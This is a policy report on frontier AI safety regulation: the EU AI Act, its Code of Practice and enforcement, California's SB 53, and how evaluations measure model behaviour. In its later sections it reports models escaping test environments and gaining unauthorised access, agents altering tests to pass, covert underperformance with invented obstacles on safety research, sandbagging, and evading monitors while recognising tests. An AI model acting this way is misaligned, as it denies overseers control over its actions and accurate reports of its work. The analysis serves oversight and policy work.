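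There are also good reasons not to standardise too much yet. Stephen Farrell told the meeting that the authorisation information agents would have to pass along was very complicated, and that nobody had shown it could be handled safely. He suggested waiting for a working example and then deciding which gaps to fill. More complete records would also reduce privacy, since an identifier that follows a diner's request through every agent and tool would be as useful to an advertiser as to an investigator. Justin Richer argued that not every part of such a system should receive all the information. This helps protect privacy, but an investigator may then have to collect evidence from several companies.

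## Frontier model safety: legal duties without technical standards, 2023 to 2026

A signed request can show which company's agent acted, but not whether the company tested the model properly beforehand. The AI Act has required such testing since August 2025 for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that only the most advanced models have. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

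Harmonised standards could supply the detail, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The Commission instead points providers to the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter in nine months, whereas the first harmonised AI standard took effect more than three years after the Commission's first request. However, unlike a harmonised standard, the Code does not create a presumption of conformity.

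### What the safety chapter requires

Some developers had already written safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, commits companies to having one. A company must describe how it assesses risks, what it will do as they grow, and when it expects its models to become more dangerous. It must give an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, within five business days of approving it.

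Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the current model has not reached. For example, a cyberattack tier might start at the point where a model breaks into a simulated company network without human help in half of its attempts.

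The company may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests. It has to justify that judgement, but it also chooses where the tiers begin and how much risk to accept. The European draft standard on risk management left the same decision to the provider.

The chapter's requirements for evaluations are stricter. A result must be accurate within the test, hold outside it, and be reproducible. Evaluators must use methods that reduce the chance of a model deceiving them by performing below its ability ("sandbagging"). Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company then sends the AI Office a report with the results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant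 evaluation.

Incident reports have fixed deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

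Finally, the company must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. One condition for automatically meeting this requirement is that the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist for this part of the chapter.

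### What the AI Office can learn from documents

Officials can check much of this without touching a model, but the documents usually leave out the more important half of the answer.

| Part of the chapter | Checkable from documents | Needs the model, its logs or the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Whether it arrived on time and covers the four risks | Whether the company follows it |
| Risk tiers | Whether each has a measurable definition | Which tier the model has reached |
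| Evaluations | Methods, scores and sample outputs | Whether a repeat gives the same scores, and whether the model held back |
| Incident reports | Dates and stated causes | Whether other incidents went unreported |
| Responsibilities | Names, roles and budgets | Whether the risk officer can really stop a release |

The five samples in a document may reveal little. If a model misbehaves in 4% of the runs in a large evaluation, five random samples have an 82% chance of containing no misbehaviour. An official would need 74 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would have to suspect that five are too few.

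An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 similarly argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify them (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Verifying them takes staff, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter had recommended 100 for the office's safety unit.

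### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models and evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

So far the AI Office seems to have used only its power to request information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

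The warning followed two incidents in the summer. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Office asked for more information, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

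On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls this a structural gap, because a model can do serious damage during internal testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

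The Code covers more than the Act does on the narrow reading. Its signatories recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and they commit to isolating models in sandboxes. But the Code is voluntary and the Commission's power to fine comes from the Act, so a company that admitted breaking the Code could still deny breaking the law.

### California and the White House

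California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name a standard. A developer can describe how it uses ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, but that standard sets no limit on how a model may behave.

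SB 53 relies on developers to set its criteria. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. A promise to run a particular test before every release is therefore enforceable. This gives developers' lawyers a reason to keep promises vague, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to use "appropriate" evaluations.

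The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House announced that the six would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

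The companies will hire auditors a month before those minimum standards are due. This gives the auditors time to learn how a company works, but an audit compares evidence with criteria, and until the standards are issued an auditor will have to use the company's own criteria or choose some. Standards for internal controls may also cover who approves a release and who keeps the records, but not what the model does.

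### The search for a standards project

No formal standards body appears to be writing a standard specifically for frontier model safety. SC 42's planned documents on red-teaming probably come closest.

The AI Office is doing some of the preparatory work itself. It held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, reported in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, it asked experts for advice on how to evaluate models with systemic risk. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter hoped it would become "a starting point for global standards".

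### Three properties that testers have started to measure

An AI agent cheats on a task when it gets credit without doing what the user asked, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

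Differences that large are informative, but small ones are harder to interpret. If each of 25 scenarios is run equally often, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats once in every 25 runs of every scenario. A user could avoid the first model's cheating by not giving it that kind of task, but could not avoid the second's.

Covert underperformance is when a model does worse work than it could and doesn't tell the user. OpenAI reported a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), after its staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The researchers gave the model matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research on improving AI capabilities. It completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing.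 The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful outputs, and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. The researchers did not find the gap's exact cause. The problem was that the model hid its lack of effort. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

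Matched tasks are a promising method because they don't depend on knowing the model's internal reasoning, but they require a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16% at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need roughly 490 independent graded items under each framing. The result would also describe only the set of tasks as a whole, and could not establish that the model held back on any particular task.

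A model's recognition that it is being tested is harder to measure than cheating or a gap in performance. Testers can count how often a model writes that it seems to be in a test, but it may recognise one without writing so. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the developer's published account of the model's tests), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

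GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker, at 0.8%. Nobody has shown that it cheated less because it recognised the scenarios as tests, and it may simply be better behaved. But the system card makes the figure harder to rely on as an estimate of its behaviour in ordinary use.

| Condition | Cheating on tasks | Covert underperformance | Recognising a test |
|---|---|---|---|
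| Definition | Each tester writes its own | The Code counts underperforming to evade oversight as deception | The Code lists it as a capability that can create risk |
| Evidence | Rates from test scenarios | Gaps between matched tasks | Mostly the model's written reasoning |
| Criterion | No agreed maximum rate | No agreed maximum gap | None, and it is unclear what a pass would be |
| Requirement | Indirect, through the duty to assess risks | The Code requires evaluators to minimise it during tests | Indirect, because results must hold outside the test |
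| Consequence | A fine only if poor risk management breaches the AI Act | The same | The same |

SB 53 comes closest to naming such behaviour in law. It requires developers to report when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert their controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to elicit the behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that quietly does poor research would often fall outside that definition.

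Requiring that a model never recognize tests would probably be a mistake, because a capable model will recognize that some tests look artificial, as a person would. People mainly want the model to behave the same way whether or not it identifies a situation as a test, and checking this requires evidence from real use.

### Neglect or unstable measurement?

One of two plausible explanations for the missing criteria is that standards bodies have not taken up these properties. The Commission did not ask CEN and CENELEC for a test for deception, and SC 42 has focused mostly on vocabulary and management. A committee can't agree on a limit such as a maximum cheating rate until someone proposes a project on the subject.

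The other explanation is that the measurements are too unstable. If OpenAI's researchers had written a standard around GPT-5.6 Sol, they might have left out a test for covert underperformance, because that model showed essentially no gap. A deeper problem is that a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. The smoke alarm standard works because an alarm is equally loud inside and outside the laboratory. With a model, two laboratories could get the same result and both be wrong about how it will behave for customers.

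Car regulators have dealt with this problem before. In 2015 US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. The EU kept its emissions standards and added tests on ordinary roads, where the software could not easily tell that it was being tested. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a road test gives a definite reading, while an inspector who watches a model write someone's research code may not know how well it could have done.

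Instability explains the lack of thresholds better than neglect does, because any acceptable cheating rate that a committee set today would be little more than a guess. Instability doesn't explain the lack of common definitions and reporting rules, which don't depend on knowing how a model behaves outside the test. Much of that gap seems to be due to neglect, since a standard could already require testers to report how many runs they made, which version of the model they used, how they counted cheating and how often the model mentioned being tested.

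### The case for early standards and the case against

Six companies are about to hire auditors. Supporters of early standards can argue that if each auditor uses its own tests, customers and officials won't be able to compare the results. The Code also lists the use of technical standards for model evaluation as one way to show that a result is reproducible, so a common method would make an existing duty easier to enforce. A common method would also help the small AI Office, because officials could repeat a known procedure instead of first working out what each company did.

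The main danger is that a standard would fix a weak test in place. Developers can train their models to pass a published test, deliberately or not. If the standard were harmonised, an authority that distrusted the test would have to prove the model unsafe by other means. Revising the test could be as slow as the approval of EN 18286, while the Code requires a company to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

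A standard might require less than the Code does. In the Code, "state of the art" means the forefront of research, beyond best practice, while in the Commission's request for standards it means accepted good practice. A company that must use the best available method to detect sandbagging has to keep up with new findings, but one that follows a three-year-old harmonised test may not have to.

These objections apply mostly to fixed tests and pass marks. They are much weaker against a standard for definitions, records and statistical methods, because evaluators could still change the scenarios and keep some of them secret. With such a standard, an auditor could check a company's claims about its tests by the end of an audit. An authority would still need a separate basis for deciding that a model cheats too often.
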